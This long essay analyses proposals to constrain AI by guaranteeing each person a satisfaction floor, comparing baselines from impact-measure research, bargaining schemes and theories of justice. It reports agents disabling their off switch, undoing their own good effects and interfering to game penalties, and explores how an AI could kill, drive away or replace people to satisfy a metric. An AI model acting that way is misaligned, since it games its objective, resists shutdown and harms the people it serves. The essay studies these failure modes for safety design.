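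Whether an AI's action counts as harmful depends on what designers compare it with. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and counts an individual as harmed if the action that is better on average is worse for them. Someone can therefore do badly under the better action without counting as harmed, if the other action would have been even worse for them. A company could similarly argue that a rival would otherwise have released a worse system, which would make almost anything the company builds count as an improvement. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad avoids this by defining the status quo as a world in which no powerful AI system takes any action, but such a world may never have been a real possibility.

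Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the temporal account by separating the harm a person suffers from the question of who harmed them. On this view Frank does suffer a harm, since he is worse off than before, but it doesn't follow that the AI harmed him. Unruh also objects that the counterfactual account confuses harms with missed benefits. If Batman means to give Robin his golf clubs and then decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but he hasn't lost anything. By the same reasoning, Grace has missed a benefit. (Unruh adds an absolute test for people who have been badly off since birth, because the temporal account can't recognise their condition as a harm.)

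Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, holds that an event harms someone only if it causes them to be worse off than before. By this definition, the AI harms neither Frank nor Grace, because it didn't cause Frank's decline and Grace ends up above her present level. That may be the right verdict when assigning blame. As a floor, however, the definition would let an AI's owner take all the future growth that people would otherwise have shared, as long as the AI pushed nobody below today's level.

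The no-AI baseline seems better for constraining an AI's choices because it isolates the difference the AI makes. But the criterion then guarantees something Frank can't check. He can tell whether he is worse off than today, but not whether he is better off than he would have been without the AI.

### Interference and offsetting

AI researchers ran into the same choice when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent the following reward at each step:

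task reward − β × d(s, s′).

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s has departed from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One proposed version of d depends on how many states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, agents that used this measure took the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone. They call this *interference*, because the agent blocks a change that would have happened anyway. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the customer ate the sushi in the baseline too, so the agents left it alone.

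A fixed-date satisfaction floor creates the same incentive. Suppose Grace wants to leave her boyfriend, who will be miserable without her. The AI has a reason to keep the couple together, because the break-up would leave him less satisfied than he was on the reference date. Under a no-AI baseline, Grace would have left him anyway, so her leaving doesn't put him below that baseline.

The no-AI baseline has a different weakness, called *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own good effects to restore the baseline. In another simulated world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

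A satisfaction floor is less prone to offsetting because an improvement never violates it. But offsetting can still occur when helping one person harms another. Suppose an AI earns a reward for relieving Frank's illness, and his paid carer loses her job as a result. She is now below her floor, the level of satisfaction she would have had without the AI. If the AI lets the illness return, she gets back to her floor, and Frank doesn't fall below his, because he would have been ill without the AI.

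Ignoring gains may also cause problems. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues that used the never-acted baseline, agents disabled their off switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. The penalties measured the agent's own options, so the result may not apply to a floor on people's satisfaction.

A stepwise baseline is meant to avoid both failures. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change counts only once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. To catch delayed effects, the agent also predicts how both states would develop if it took no further action.

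| Baseline in the experiments | Equivalent for a floor | Interference | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fixed date | yes | no |
| Agent never acted | No AI | no | yes |
| Agent skipped its latest action | Stepwise | no | no |

### What later work found

The stepwise baseline did best in these experiments, but two years later some of the same researchers advised against it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. From then on, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

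Krakovna gives a more alarming version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted on LessWrong under the name Vika (2020). An agent accelerates a car towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to brake.

If the stepwise baseline were a hard floor instead of a penalty, it would forbid surgery. A patient cut open and then abandoned is worse off than one left untouched, so the first cut would fail. If the AI made that cut anyway, the baseline would become a patient bleeding to death, and very poor surgery would pass.

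Doing nothing is also a bad standard for any system that people rely on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. A satisfaction floor based on doing nothing becomes easier to meet as people hand over more to the AI. Once the AI runs the hospitals, doing nothing means abandoning the patients, so almost any treatment would meet the floor.

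The 2020 paper again compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted. It defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with its task reward removed, it could still score better by departing from its default behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their new method, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, removes this incentive when nothing in the environment depends on chance. In the sushi world, an agent using the exact version of the method interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. With a neural-network version, adding the baseline reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05.

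The comparison is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a visitor enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor from breaking the vase, and it shouldn't break the vase itself if the visitor wouldn't have. To judge the agent correctly, a designer has to know whether the visitor would have broken the vase, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to find that out except in a simulation. Floors for individuals have the same problem. If one worker in ten would have lost their job without the AI, a designer who knows only that rate can't tell which workers' floors should include the loss.

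Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects on things like the weather. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent under a strong penalty may then do nothing. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) would count only effects the agent can predict.

Offsetting is harder to settle because it is sometimes desirable. An agent should close the door it opened, but it shouldn't put the vase back on the belt. Vika suggests keeping the never-acted baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, so that it gains nothing by putting it back. Lindner and colleagues reply that some tasks have no clear end and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist being switched off, and they consider the problem unsolved. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can badly hurt people who have since made decisions based on it. They see comparing over short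 periods as a possible compromise. There is still no agreed answer, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) returned to the stepwise baseline.

The AI's forecasts can also lead it to interfere. Davidad proposes penalising an AI for making the world diverge from its status quo course, but he points out that the AI could then take control of irrelevant things to make them turn out as predicted. If it had predicted that Grace would stay with her boyfriend, it would have a reason to make sure she did. His remedy is to leave the AI deeply uncertain about what people will decide, without even probabilities for their choices. The best way to limit the worst possible divergence is then to leave people alone. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* asked how an AI could follow this rule and still achieve its goals, since almost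 everything it did would indirectly affect people.

### Davidad's lottery

Many outcomes could leave everyone at least as satisfied as they would be without the AI, and people will disagree about which is best. Davidad would let stakeholders submit their own models and specifications, then search for a "Nash bargaining solution with respect to the random dictator policy". The random dictator is again a person picked by lottery. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if talks failed, which here is the average result of the lottery. Like the floor, it doesn't require comparing satisfaction between people, because changing one person's scale multiplies every option's product by the same number.

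In reply to criticism, davidad explained that the dictator doesn't get to dictate everything. They only choose among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. The no-AI baseline therefore limits what anyone can impose, and the lottery determines how people share the gains. (In Vanessa Kosoy's bargaining scheme, by contrast, the comparison point is everyone dying.)

Suppose Ivo believes that Ana is a heretic who deserves to suffer. The table shows five things an AI could do, measured as changes from the world without the AI.

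| Option | Ana | Ivo |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | +10 | 0 |
| Ivo's favourite among harmless options | 0 | +8 |
| Compromise | +7 | +7 |
| Ana suffers somewhat | −50 | +9 |
| Ana suffers as much as possible | −1,000 | +10 |

Under davidad's rule, only the first three are available. The lottery gives Ana an average of 5 and Ivo an average of 4. They settle on the compromise, which improves on the lottery by 2 points for Ana and 3 for Ivo, a product of 6. No other option is better for both.

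If the dictator could choose anything, Ivo would choose to make Ana suffer as much as possible, and the lottery would give Ana an average of −495 and Ivo an average of 5. The compromise is now 502 points better than the lottery for Ana but only 2 better for Ivo, a product of 1,004. Making Ana suffer somewhat is 445 points better than the lottery for her and 4 better for him, a product of 1,780, the highest of any option. Ana would therefore accept a deal that leaves her 50 points worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

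This is Thomas Cederborg's objection to unrestricted random dictators. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* applies it to a form of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In this form, delegates negotiate on people's behalf, and if they fail to agree, a random dictator decides. A note later added to an online reference page about the proposal, quoted in a comment on the post, concedes that the lottery gives such people "an outsized and potentially fatal amount of power".

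A few fanatics would be enough, because a powerful AI could make their threats extremely severe. If one person in a million would use the lottery to lower Ana's satisfaction by a billion points, her expected loss is 1,000 points.

Cederborg accepted that davidad's version rules out such punishments, but replied that it has another problem if Ivo has a *hostile preference*, a preference that someone else fare badly. If Ivo hates living in a world where an AI lets Ana escape punishment, even the compromise may leave him worse off than he would be without AI.

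### Manipulating the baseline

If people's satisfaction on a reference date sets their floors, some can gain by changing conditions before that date. If a company seizes Ben's land the day before, the seizure lowers Ben's floor and raises the company owner's. A government could borrow money to pay everyone a bonus that week, leaving the AI to maintain the higher satisfaction after the money has gone. The AI's developer, by contrast, gains from lower floors because they are easier to meet. A designer could prevent some of this by choosing a date before anyone knew a baseline would be set, but would then need records of how satisfied each person was at that time.

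If the baseline is what happens when talks fail, parties can improve their position by preparing for failure. A bargaining model by Sákovics and co-authors assumes that an agreement reflects how the parties would resolve their conflict without one. *Strategic Investments in Bargaining Positions* gives arms spending, legal costs and looking for another job as examples of how a party can raise what it would get without a deal. These efforts also use up some of what the parties could have shared.

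Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units of benefit from an AI, and each would get 20 without a deal. They split the remaining 60 equally and end up with 50 each. If one spends 10 on weapons that would guarantee it 50 without a deal, it gets 50 plus half of the remaining 30, or 65, and keeps 55 after paying for the weapons. The other gets only 35, so it has a reason to arm too. If both arm, each gets 50 and keeps 40, which is 10 less than if neither had armed.

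Parties can also misstate how they would fare without a deal, which they often know better than anyone else. If the baseline is a world without the AI, Grace gains by insisting that she would have been a very successful translator, and the developer gains by saying that the profession was dying out anyway. Neither can prove their claim, because no one can observe that world.

One safeguard is to fix the comparison in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that charges for an AI agent's outside effects by comparing each action with a safe default. The contract specifies the default, so the operator can't see the charge first and then pick the default that minimizes it. A similar contract could fix the forecasts behind people's floors before the AI starts work. But if the developer writes those forecasts,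 it can make Frank's floor easier to meet by predicting a steeper decline for him.

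## When today's level is misery or injustice

Even a baseline that nobody has manipulated carries over whatever is wrong with the present. Suppose Ana's satisfaction is 8 today and Chi's is 2, so the criterion guarantees them at least those levels. An AI can leave Chi at 2 and still meet the criterion, but it violates the criterion if it lowers Ana to 7.9, even though she would still be almost six points above Chi.

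### How low some floors would be

The Gallup World Poll gives the best idea of how many people are in Chi's position. It asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. They judge their life as a whole rather than report their mood. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026, *International evidence on happiness and social media*) use these answers for the World Happiness Report's country rankings because answers about emotions depend more on what happened that day. They average three years of surveys, typically with about 1,000 people per country each year.

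For 2023 to 2025, Finland has the highest average, at 7.76. Near the bottom, Zimbabwe averages 3.35, Malawi 3.28 and Sierra Leone 3.25. Afghanistan averages 1.45, which is 1.8 points below Sierra Leone. KabulNow's *Afghanistan Named the Saddest Country in the World Again* (2026) gives the average for Afghan women as 1.26. Helliwell and colleagues imagine a country called Dystopia, which has the world's worst national figure on each of six measures, including income, healthy life expectancy and freedom. They calculate that its people would average 1.16, a tenth of a point below Afghan women today.

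The criterion sets a separate floor for each person, so national averages don't show how many people have a low one. Gallup classifies people as "suffering" if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years at 4 or lower. Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* puts the worldwide share at 12% in 2023, which would be roughly 700 million people aged 15 or over. Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives* reports 7% for 2024, but that is a median across 142 countries, so a small country counts as much as India. The median was 12% in 2014. Neither the worldwide share nor the median includes everyone with a low floor. If Chi is at 2 but expects to reach 6 within five years, Gallup doesn't count her as suffering, yet the criterion guarantees her only 2.

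A floor on these answers would not protect people who already give the lowest one, because they would meet it whatever an AI did to them. Gallup's *Afghans Lose Hope Under the Taliban*, on a survey taken a year after the Taliban returned to power, reports that 26% of Afghans rated their lives 0, the bottom rung. A no-AI baseline could protect even fewer people, since 39% expected to be on the bottom rung in five years.

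Setting the floor at a fixed date also builds the effects of recent disasters into it. According to Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change*, average ratings in eight countries, including Lebanon, Yemen and Venezuela, have fallen by more than a point since 2006–2010. For the average Lebanese person, a floor set in those years would be over a point higher than one set now.

### When one person's 8 depends on another's 2

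Saying that Chi has less than Ana compares two people, and the floor works without such comparisons. That was one of its attractions, but it also means that the criterion ignores how badly off Chi is. Economists ended up in the same position, as Sen describes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999). In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing people's satisfaction had no scientific basis. That left Pareto's test, which Sen says "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues". Almost every economic event helps some people and hurts others, as the London Review of Books' review of *On Ethics and Economics* points out, so economists who refused to compare gains with losses could judge hardly any events. Robbins concluded in 1938 that economic science could not show that free trade was justifiable.

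Sen had made the criticism more vividly in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), where he concluded that a society can be Pareto-optimal and still be disgusting. An economy can be Pareto-optimal while some people live in luxury and others are close to starving, as long as nobody can help the starving without reducing the pleasures of the rich. In another of his examples, letting Rome burn was Pareto-optimal if saving it would have made the emperor Nero feel worse.

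A satisfaction floor does better than Pareto optimality in one version of the Nero case and just as badly in another. If the fire hasn't started, the floor forbids an AI from starting one for Nero's enjoyment, because the Romans would fall below today's level of satisfaction. But if Rome is already burning on the reference date and Nero is enjoying the view, the floor forbids the AI from putting the fire out.

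The criterion also blocks the transfer of Ana's land when the transfer would be restitution. Suppose Ana's family drove Chi's family off the land two generations ago, and Ana now makes Chi work it for almost nothing, keeping Chi's identity papers so that she can't leave. The transfer would still lower Ana's satisfaction from 8 to 7, so it fails, just as it did when Ana had acquired the land honestly. Her score doesn't reflect how she got the land. The criterion even forbids the AI to return Chi's papers if losing a captive worker would lower Ana's score by a tenth of a point.

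Critics of unanimity voting raised a similar objection long before anyone applied it to AI. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, divide the objection into two complaints. One is that the rule treats options unequally, because a single supporter can keep the status quo while any alternative needs everyone's support. The other is that it treats people unequally, because anyone who likes the present arrangements can impose them on the rest. In their example, five voters decide by a two-thirds rule. If three want a change and two don't, the status quo stays. It also stays if all five switch sides, so it wins whichever side has the three votes.

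The floor has a stronger form of the same bias. The transfer fails because it takes a point from Ana, even though it benefits Ben and Chi. A reverse transfer that benefited Ana but left Ben and Chi worse off would also fail.

Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, suspected that the theory was designed to have this bias. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes his charge that Buchanan and Tullock used unanimity to put "a stamp of approval" on whatever governments already do. The foreword to Econlib's edition of *The Calculus of Consent* calls early complaints about the book's conservatism shortsighted, because the book inspired much research on alternatives to ordinary majority voting. But that doesn't answer the complaint, since a unanimity rule lets one person block each reform no matter how much research it inspires.

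### In defence of present levels

Buchanan answered that critics need some standard for calling the status quo unjust, and that a standard people haven't agreed to is only the critic's private opinion. Munger and Vanberg think that anyone who objects to the status quo's privileged position has to supply such a standard. This argument has some force for AI, because a designer could reasonably not want a machine to decide which of eight billion people gained their satisfaction fairly.

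But to avoid judging Ana, the AI would have to leave her case to other people, which a fixed-date baseline doesn't allow. If a court orders Ana to give back the land, she will fall below 8, so the AI has a reason to obstruct the court. A no-AI baseline avoids this because Ana's floor would already include the loss, but the AI still can't help Chi win a case she would otherwise have lost.

Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity also depends on people not knowing which side of future votes they will be on. A floor set at today's levels removes that uncertainty, since everyone already knows roughly where they stand. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chi would expect an average of 6 from the treatment, with a minimum of 4, and an average of 7 from the transfer, with a minimum of 6. They would have no reason to give Ana a veto. They would probably want insurance against an AI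 that ruins them, but that supports a guarantee against falling very low, not a guarantee of 8 to whoever starts there.

Defenders can also point out that the floor is only a minimum and that V can give extra weight to the worst off. How much this helps depends on the options. Suppose the AI could also open a private clinic that Ana and Ben can afford and Chi can't, which would put Ana at 10, Ben at 7 and Chi at 2. The clinic passes the floor with a total of 19, one point more than the treatment, so an AI that maximises the total leaves Chi at 2. Sen notes a related flaw in maximising totals, which gives a smaller share of income to someone who gets less satisfaction from it because of a disability. An AI that gives Chi's gains more weight would choose the treatment and raise her to 4. It still couldn't choose the transfer, which would raise her to 6, because the transfer fails the floor.

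The transfer could meet the criterion if Chi compensated Ana. Munger and Vanberg explain that Buchanan required the winners to actually pay compensation, not just be able to. If Chi gave up a point to restore the one Ana lost, the three would end up at 8, 8 and 5. Everyone would meet their floor and Chi would be much better off than today, but she would have had to compensate the woman who was holding her papers.

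Britain did something similar in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies. Parliament set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. A very productive AI might be able to pay Ana out of new wealth, without taking anything from Chi. But Ana would still be rewarded for mistreating Chi, and if she values her power over Chi for its own sake, money may not make up for losing it.

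The last defence is pragmatic. Munger and Vanberg quote the political scientist Barry Weingast, who says that founding pacts often contain protections for powerful groups, and that others put up with them because they would otherwise have no democracy. Similarly, Chi might accept a guarantee for Ana if Ana could otherwise stop the AI from being built, since 4 is better than 2.

This is probably the best argument for protecting existing holdings, but it supports a floor other than today's level. What Ana will accept depends on how she would do without a deal. If she expects to lose half her land in a revolt and end up at 6, a guarantee of 6.5 should be enough to win her agreement. The argument explains why a bargain might include floors for landowners and governments, who need them least, but it doesn't justify one for people like Chi, who have no power to block anything.

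### One threshold for everyone

Philosophers have proposed several rules that depend on how well off people are, not just on whether they have lost anything. To compare them, suppose the AI has to choose one of six options outright. Besides the four already described, it could transfer Ana's land mostly to Ben, or divide everything equally with some loss of efficiency. The weighted total counts the first point of anyone's satisfaction as 10, the second as 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth.

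| Option | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Weighted total | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 111 | none |
| Clinic | 10 | 7 | 2 | 19 | 123 | today's floors, then highest total |
| Treatment | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 131 | today's floors, then highest weighted total |
| Transfer mostly to Ben | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 144 | threshold of 5, then highest total |
| Transfer | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 | 146 | highest weighted total |
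| Equal shares | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 141 | highest minimum |

Harry Frankfurt (1987), in *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of some resource to survive, and there are only forty units. Equal shares of four would kill them all, while unequal shares could save eight. A designer who agreed with Frankfurt could replace the individual floors with a single threshold T:

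s_i(x) ≥ T for every i in N.

With a threshold of 5, only the three options that make Ana worse off pass. An AI that maximises the total then chooses the transfer mostly to Ben, which raises Chi from 2 to 5 and Ben from 5 to 10 and lowers Ana from 8 to 7. With a threshold of 6, it chooses the ordinary transfer. With a threshold of 7, no option passes. Today's world fails a threshold of 5, so the AI can't choose to do nothing, as it can when the floor is set at today's levels. If even one person has an illness that keeps them at 3 whatever anyone does, any threshold above 3 rules out every option.

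It therefore matters where the threshold is set. Roger Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, places it at the point where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. The spectator would feel compassion for the destitute but not for rich people whose neighbours are even richer. Crisp gives benefits to people below the threshold more weight the worse off they are, and gives no priority to anyone above it.

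Paula Casal (2007), in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*, accepts that it is especially important for people to have enough, but rejects the claim that how benefits are shared no longer matters once they do. In the table, for example, the transfer mostly to Ben leaves Chi one point lower and Ben two points higher than the ordinary transfer does, although Ben is already ahead of her. Chi still has enough at 5, so a pure threshold gives no grounds for objecting.

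Raising the threshold leaves more people below it, so the AI has to decide whom to help first. If the threshold is 5 and the AI only tries to get as many people as possible to that level, it will lift a hundred people from 4.9 to 5 before it lifts one person from 0 to 4. Crisp's extra weight for the worse off avoids this result. But a designer who accepts that weighting below the threshold has to explain why it shouldn't also apply above it. Casal recommends combining thresholds with other principles of fairness.

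Some AI researchers also want a common minimum in place of people's own preferences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes an "objective floor" of properties that an AI system must never violate, with room for different values above it. It concedes that such a floor "rules out a vast array of actual human preferences", which would presumably include Ana's wish to keep Chi's papers. The floor therefore lacks much of what made the satisfaction criterion attractive, since people who would all agree not to be made worse off may not agree on what belongs in an objective floor.

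### Helping the worst off first

*Maximin* is the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made it famous, though Rawls applied it to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income, not to people's satisfaction. In the table, maximin selects equal shares. Compared with the ordinary transfer, Chi gains half a point, Ana loses half a point and Ben loses one and a half. Maximin would still select equal shares if Chi gained only a hundredth of a point.

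Maximin can also leave everyone else unprotected. If someone is at 0 with a condition the AI can't treat, the minimum is 0 whatever happens. Simple maximin then ranks today's world equal to one in which everyone else has also fallen to 0. Leximin, a common fix, breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off person in each world, then the third, and so on. It would rank today's world higher, but it still wouldn't guarantee Ana her 8.

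The max-min floor that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest for AI is also a maximin rule, but if today's world is the zero point, it compares people's gains instead of their levels. It then guarantees that nobody loses, but only by ignoring who was badly off to begin with. In the table, the smallest gain is zero under both the treatment and the clinic, because Ana gains nothing from the treatment and Chi gains nothing from the clinic. Wojtowicz and colleagues break such ties with a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. With equal weights, that selects the clinic and leaves Chi at 2.

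A less extreme option is to give extra weight to the worse off, as the weighted total does. Derek Parfit called this the Priority View in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). This view selects the ordinary transfer. Switching from that to the transfer mostly to Ben would give Ben his ninth and tenth points, worth 2 + 1 = 3, but take away Chi's sixth, worth 5. Switching instead to equal shares would help Chi by 2 but set Ana back by 2 and Ben by 5.

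Extra weight for the worse off lets Ana fall below her floor, and in a large population it can leave Chi unprotected too. Suppose the transfer has gone ahead and Chi is at 6. Lowering her to 2 again would subtract 26 weighted points, and raising someone from 9 to 10 adds one, so raising 27 people from 9 to 10 would justify returning Chi to 2. Steeper weights raise the number of people needed, but with billions of people there may always be enough small gains to outweigh one large loss, a trade that an individual floor rules out.

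All three rules also require comparisons between people, which today's floors avoid. A common threshold requires a 5 to mean the same for Ana as for Chi. Maximin requires knowing who is worst off. The weighted total also requires knowing how large one person's gain is compared with another's loss. The ladder question asks about the best and worst possible life "for you", so it isn't designed for these comparisons. People who have learned to expect little may also place themselves higher than their circumstances suggest.

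A designer could keep part of the guarantee by setting each person's floor at 5 or their present level, whichever is lower. Ana's and Ben's floors would then be 5 and Chi's would be 2. Today's world always passes, so the AI always has a permitted action. All the other options in the table pass too, and an AI that maximises the weighted total would choose the ordinary transfer. Once Chi had reached 6, a new floor of 5 would protect her from the twenty-seven people. However, Ana could lose up to three points, and whether she lost them for a good reason would depend entirely on V. That seems a reasonable risk to accept in order to be able to end Chi's mistreatment, but people in Ana's position are unlikely to accept it as readily as a promise that they will lose nothing.

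### Lives worse than none

For some people, a guarantee of their present level is no benefit. Hana has a painful illness and believes, on careful reflection, that it would have been better never to have lived. If 0 now stands for a life neither better nor worse than never having lived, Hana might be at −3. The criterion requires the AI to keep her from falling below −3 but not to relieve her pain, so another year like the last one would satisfy the criterion.

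The floor also allows the AI to give Hana many more such years. Suppose she has ten years left and the AI discovers how to extend that to fifty without treating the illness. Her satisfaction at any moment is still −3, so she meets a floor that applies moment by moment. But if each year's satisfaction is added up, the total for the rest of her life falls from −30 to −150 by her own standard. A floor on that total would rule this out.

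Nobody knows how many people are in Hana's position. Gallup's ladder doesn't mark the neutral point, where a life is no better than none. The bottom of the ladder is the worst life a person can imagine for themselves, so the neutral point could be at 1, at 3 or somewhere else. Chi's life, at 2 on the ladder, is worth living if the neutral point is 1 but not if it is 3. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, a forum post that estimates the number of such lives from survey data, has to assume a neutral point, which it calls very uncertain and says varies between countries and even between people. It also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill on how hard the scale is to interpret.

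Raising Hana's floor to the neutral point doesn't work if the AI can't treat her illness, because no action can then meet that floor and every action is forbidden again. A designer could instead make relief for people below neutral the first priority in V, pursued as far as everyone else's floors allow, but those floors may not allow much. If the only effective painkiller is scarce and Ana takes it for a mild complaint, giving it to Hana could lower Ana from 8 to 7.9. Unless the AI can make up that tenth of a point in some other way, the criterion requires it to leave Hana in pain.

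Raising the floor to neutral is also dangerous if the designer counts death as 0. An AI that considered only these numbers could kill Hana without her consent and record a rise from −3 to 0. She may still want to live, perhaps for her children or because she hopes for a cure, even if she thinks her life so far has been worse than no life at all.

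## Who counts as "everyone": removing, replacing and creating people

An AI that counts only people who are still alive doesn't have to score Hana's death, because she drops out of the count. Ana, Ben and Chi have satisfaction levels of 8, 5 and 2 today, so the lowest is 2 and the average is 5. If Chi dies, the lowest rises to 5 and the average to 6.5, although Ana and Ben are no better off.

Whether this passes depends on what "everyone" means. On the *whoever-exists reading*, it means the people who exist when someone assesses the outcome. On the *fixed-list reading*, it means the particular people alive today, each followed individually. The table shows how the figures change when an AI alters the population.

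| | Levels | Lowest | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8, 5, 2 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Chi dies | 8, 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| One easily pleased person replaces all three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three easily pleased people replace all three | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Everyone dies | none | none | none | 0 |

Every row passes on the whoever-exists reading. After Chi's death, Ana and Ben still meet their floors, and the AI no longer checks Chi's. The newcomers have no level today, so a designer would have to assign them a floor, but they would be more satisfied than Ana, Ben or Chi is now. Even the empty world passes because it contains no one below their floor, just as a building site with no visitors complies with a rule that all visitors must wear a helmet.

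Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, applies this logic to having children. A duty to make every person as happy as possible covers any child a couple has, but they don't breach it by having none, because only treating a real person badly would breach it. Narveson was defending the freedom to remain childless, and on his view killing someone would still harm that person. An AI that checks floors only for survivors would not count that harm.

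Narveson also shows why a rising average can mislead. The king of Fervia, an imaginary country, announces that the Fervians' general happiness will soon increase greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. The king has only changed whom he counts, as an AI does when it removes Chi.

An AI could exploit this without killing anyone. If it ran a city's public services, it could neglect the unhappiest residents until they moved away. Ordinary surveys already have a mild form of the problem. Gallup's 2023 survey of Ukraine, for example, missed everyone who had fled or died.

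### The replacement objection

Utilitarianism faces a similar problem. If only total well-being matters, painlessly killing everyone does no harm overall as long as equally happy people replace them. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson's 1984 statement of this objection and complains that academics have barely mentioned it since. They have paid much more attention to a parallel objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that the only duty is to minimise suffering. That view seems to recommend killing everyone without replacing them. Knutsson argues that such objections are at least as persuasive against ordinary utilitarianism.

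In the thought experiment "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all sentient beings on the planet and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. Utilitarianism implies that doing so is right if total well-being would end up even slightly higher. The same holds if the world is already a paradise without suffering and the replacements would be a little happier.

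The whoever-exists reading permits some replacements that utilitarianism rules out. For example, it allows an AI to replace Ana, Ben and Chi with one person at 10, which a utilitarian would refuse to do because the total would fall from 15 to 10. But the floor never requires a replacement. The danger is greatest when V is total satisfaction and the floor covers whoever exists, because the AI then has a reason to replace the three with people at 10 and is allowed to do it.

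The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues in *Practical Ethics* that some animals may be replaceable, but beings who see themselves as existing over time are not, because killing them frustrates their wishes for the future. This argument would protect Chi only if the AI kept counting her wishes after her death, which it doesn't do on the whoever-exists reading.

Knutsson considers three other replies. One is that replacement would not be so bad. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about wiser and happier successors replacing humans, and about blissful robots eventually filling the sky, although as far as Knutsson knows he has never recommended killing anyone to bring this about. Knutsson answers that creating extra happiness is not enough to justify killing, which seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone about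 to commit murder.

Utilitarians also say that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson agrees that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly better even by utilitarian standards, since a failed attempt to replace humanity could prevent a vast amount of happiness or cause a vast amount of suffering. But he thinks someone might one day be confident enough in an AI's values that replacing everyone would be the better choice by those standards. An AI with utilitarian values might use people as raw material, or starve them by taking the resources they live on, to pursue larger projects elsewhere in the universe.

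The remaining reply is that utilitarians should train themselves to follow ordinary moral rules, since people who calculate in every case tend to do worse by utilitarian standards. Someone with those habits would never kill everyone. Knutsson objects that this doesn't make the killing wrong when it would produce the best result. If utilitarians should ever set their habits aside and calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high. For an AI designer, the reply amounts to advice to add a rule against killing, which the whoever-exists reading lacks.

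Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed private utopias as a lower bound on the future, thinks a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill everyone alive because it could use the same atoms to make happier minds. She mentions two possible remedies, counting only people who already exist and penalizing death very heavily, but thinks the penalty would be hard to add without creating other problems. The fixed-list reading counts only existing people, but it still needs a score for death.

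### How death scores

Chi stays on a fixed list after she dies, so the designer has to decide what s_i is for a person who no longer exists. If the AI's software skips missing values, as many programs do when averaging, the list gets shorter with every death. The AI then treats "everyone" as whoever exists, even though its designer specified a fixed list.

One option is to score death as 0, which on Gallup's ladder is the worst life a person can imagine for themselves. An AI that killed Chi, who is at 2, would then fail the criterion. But an AI could kill people already at 0, where many Afghans placed themselves in Gallup's survey, and still meet the criterion.

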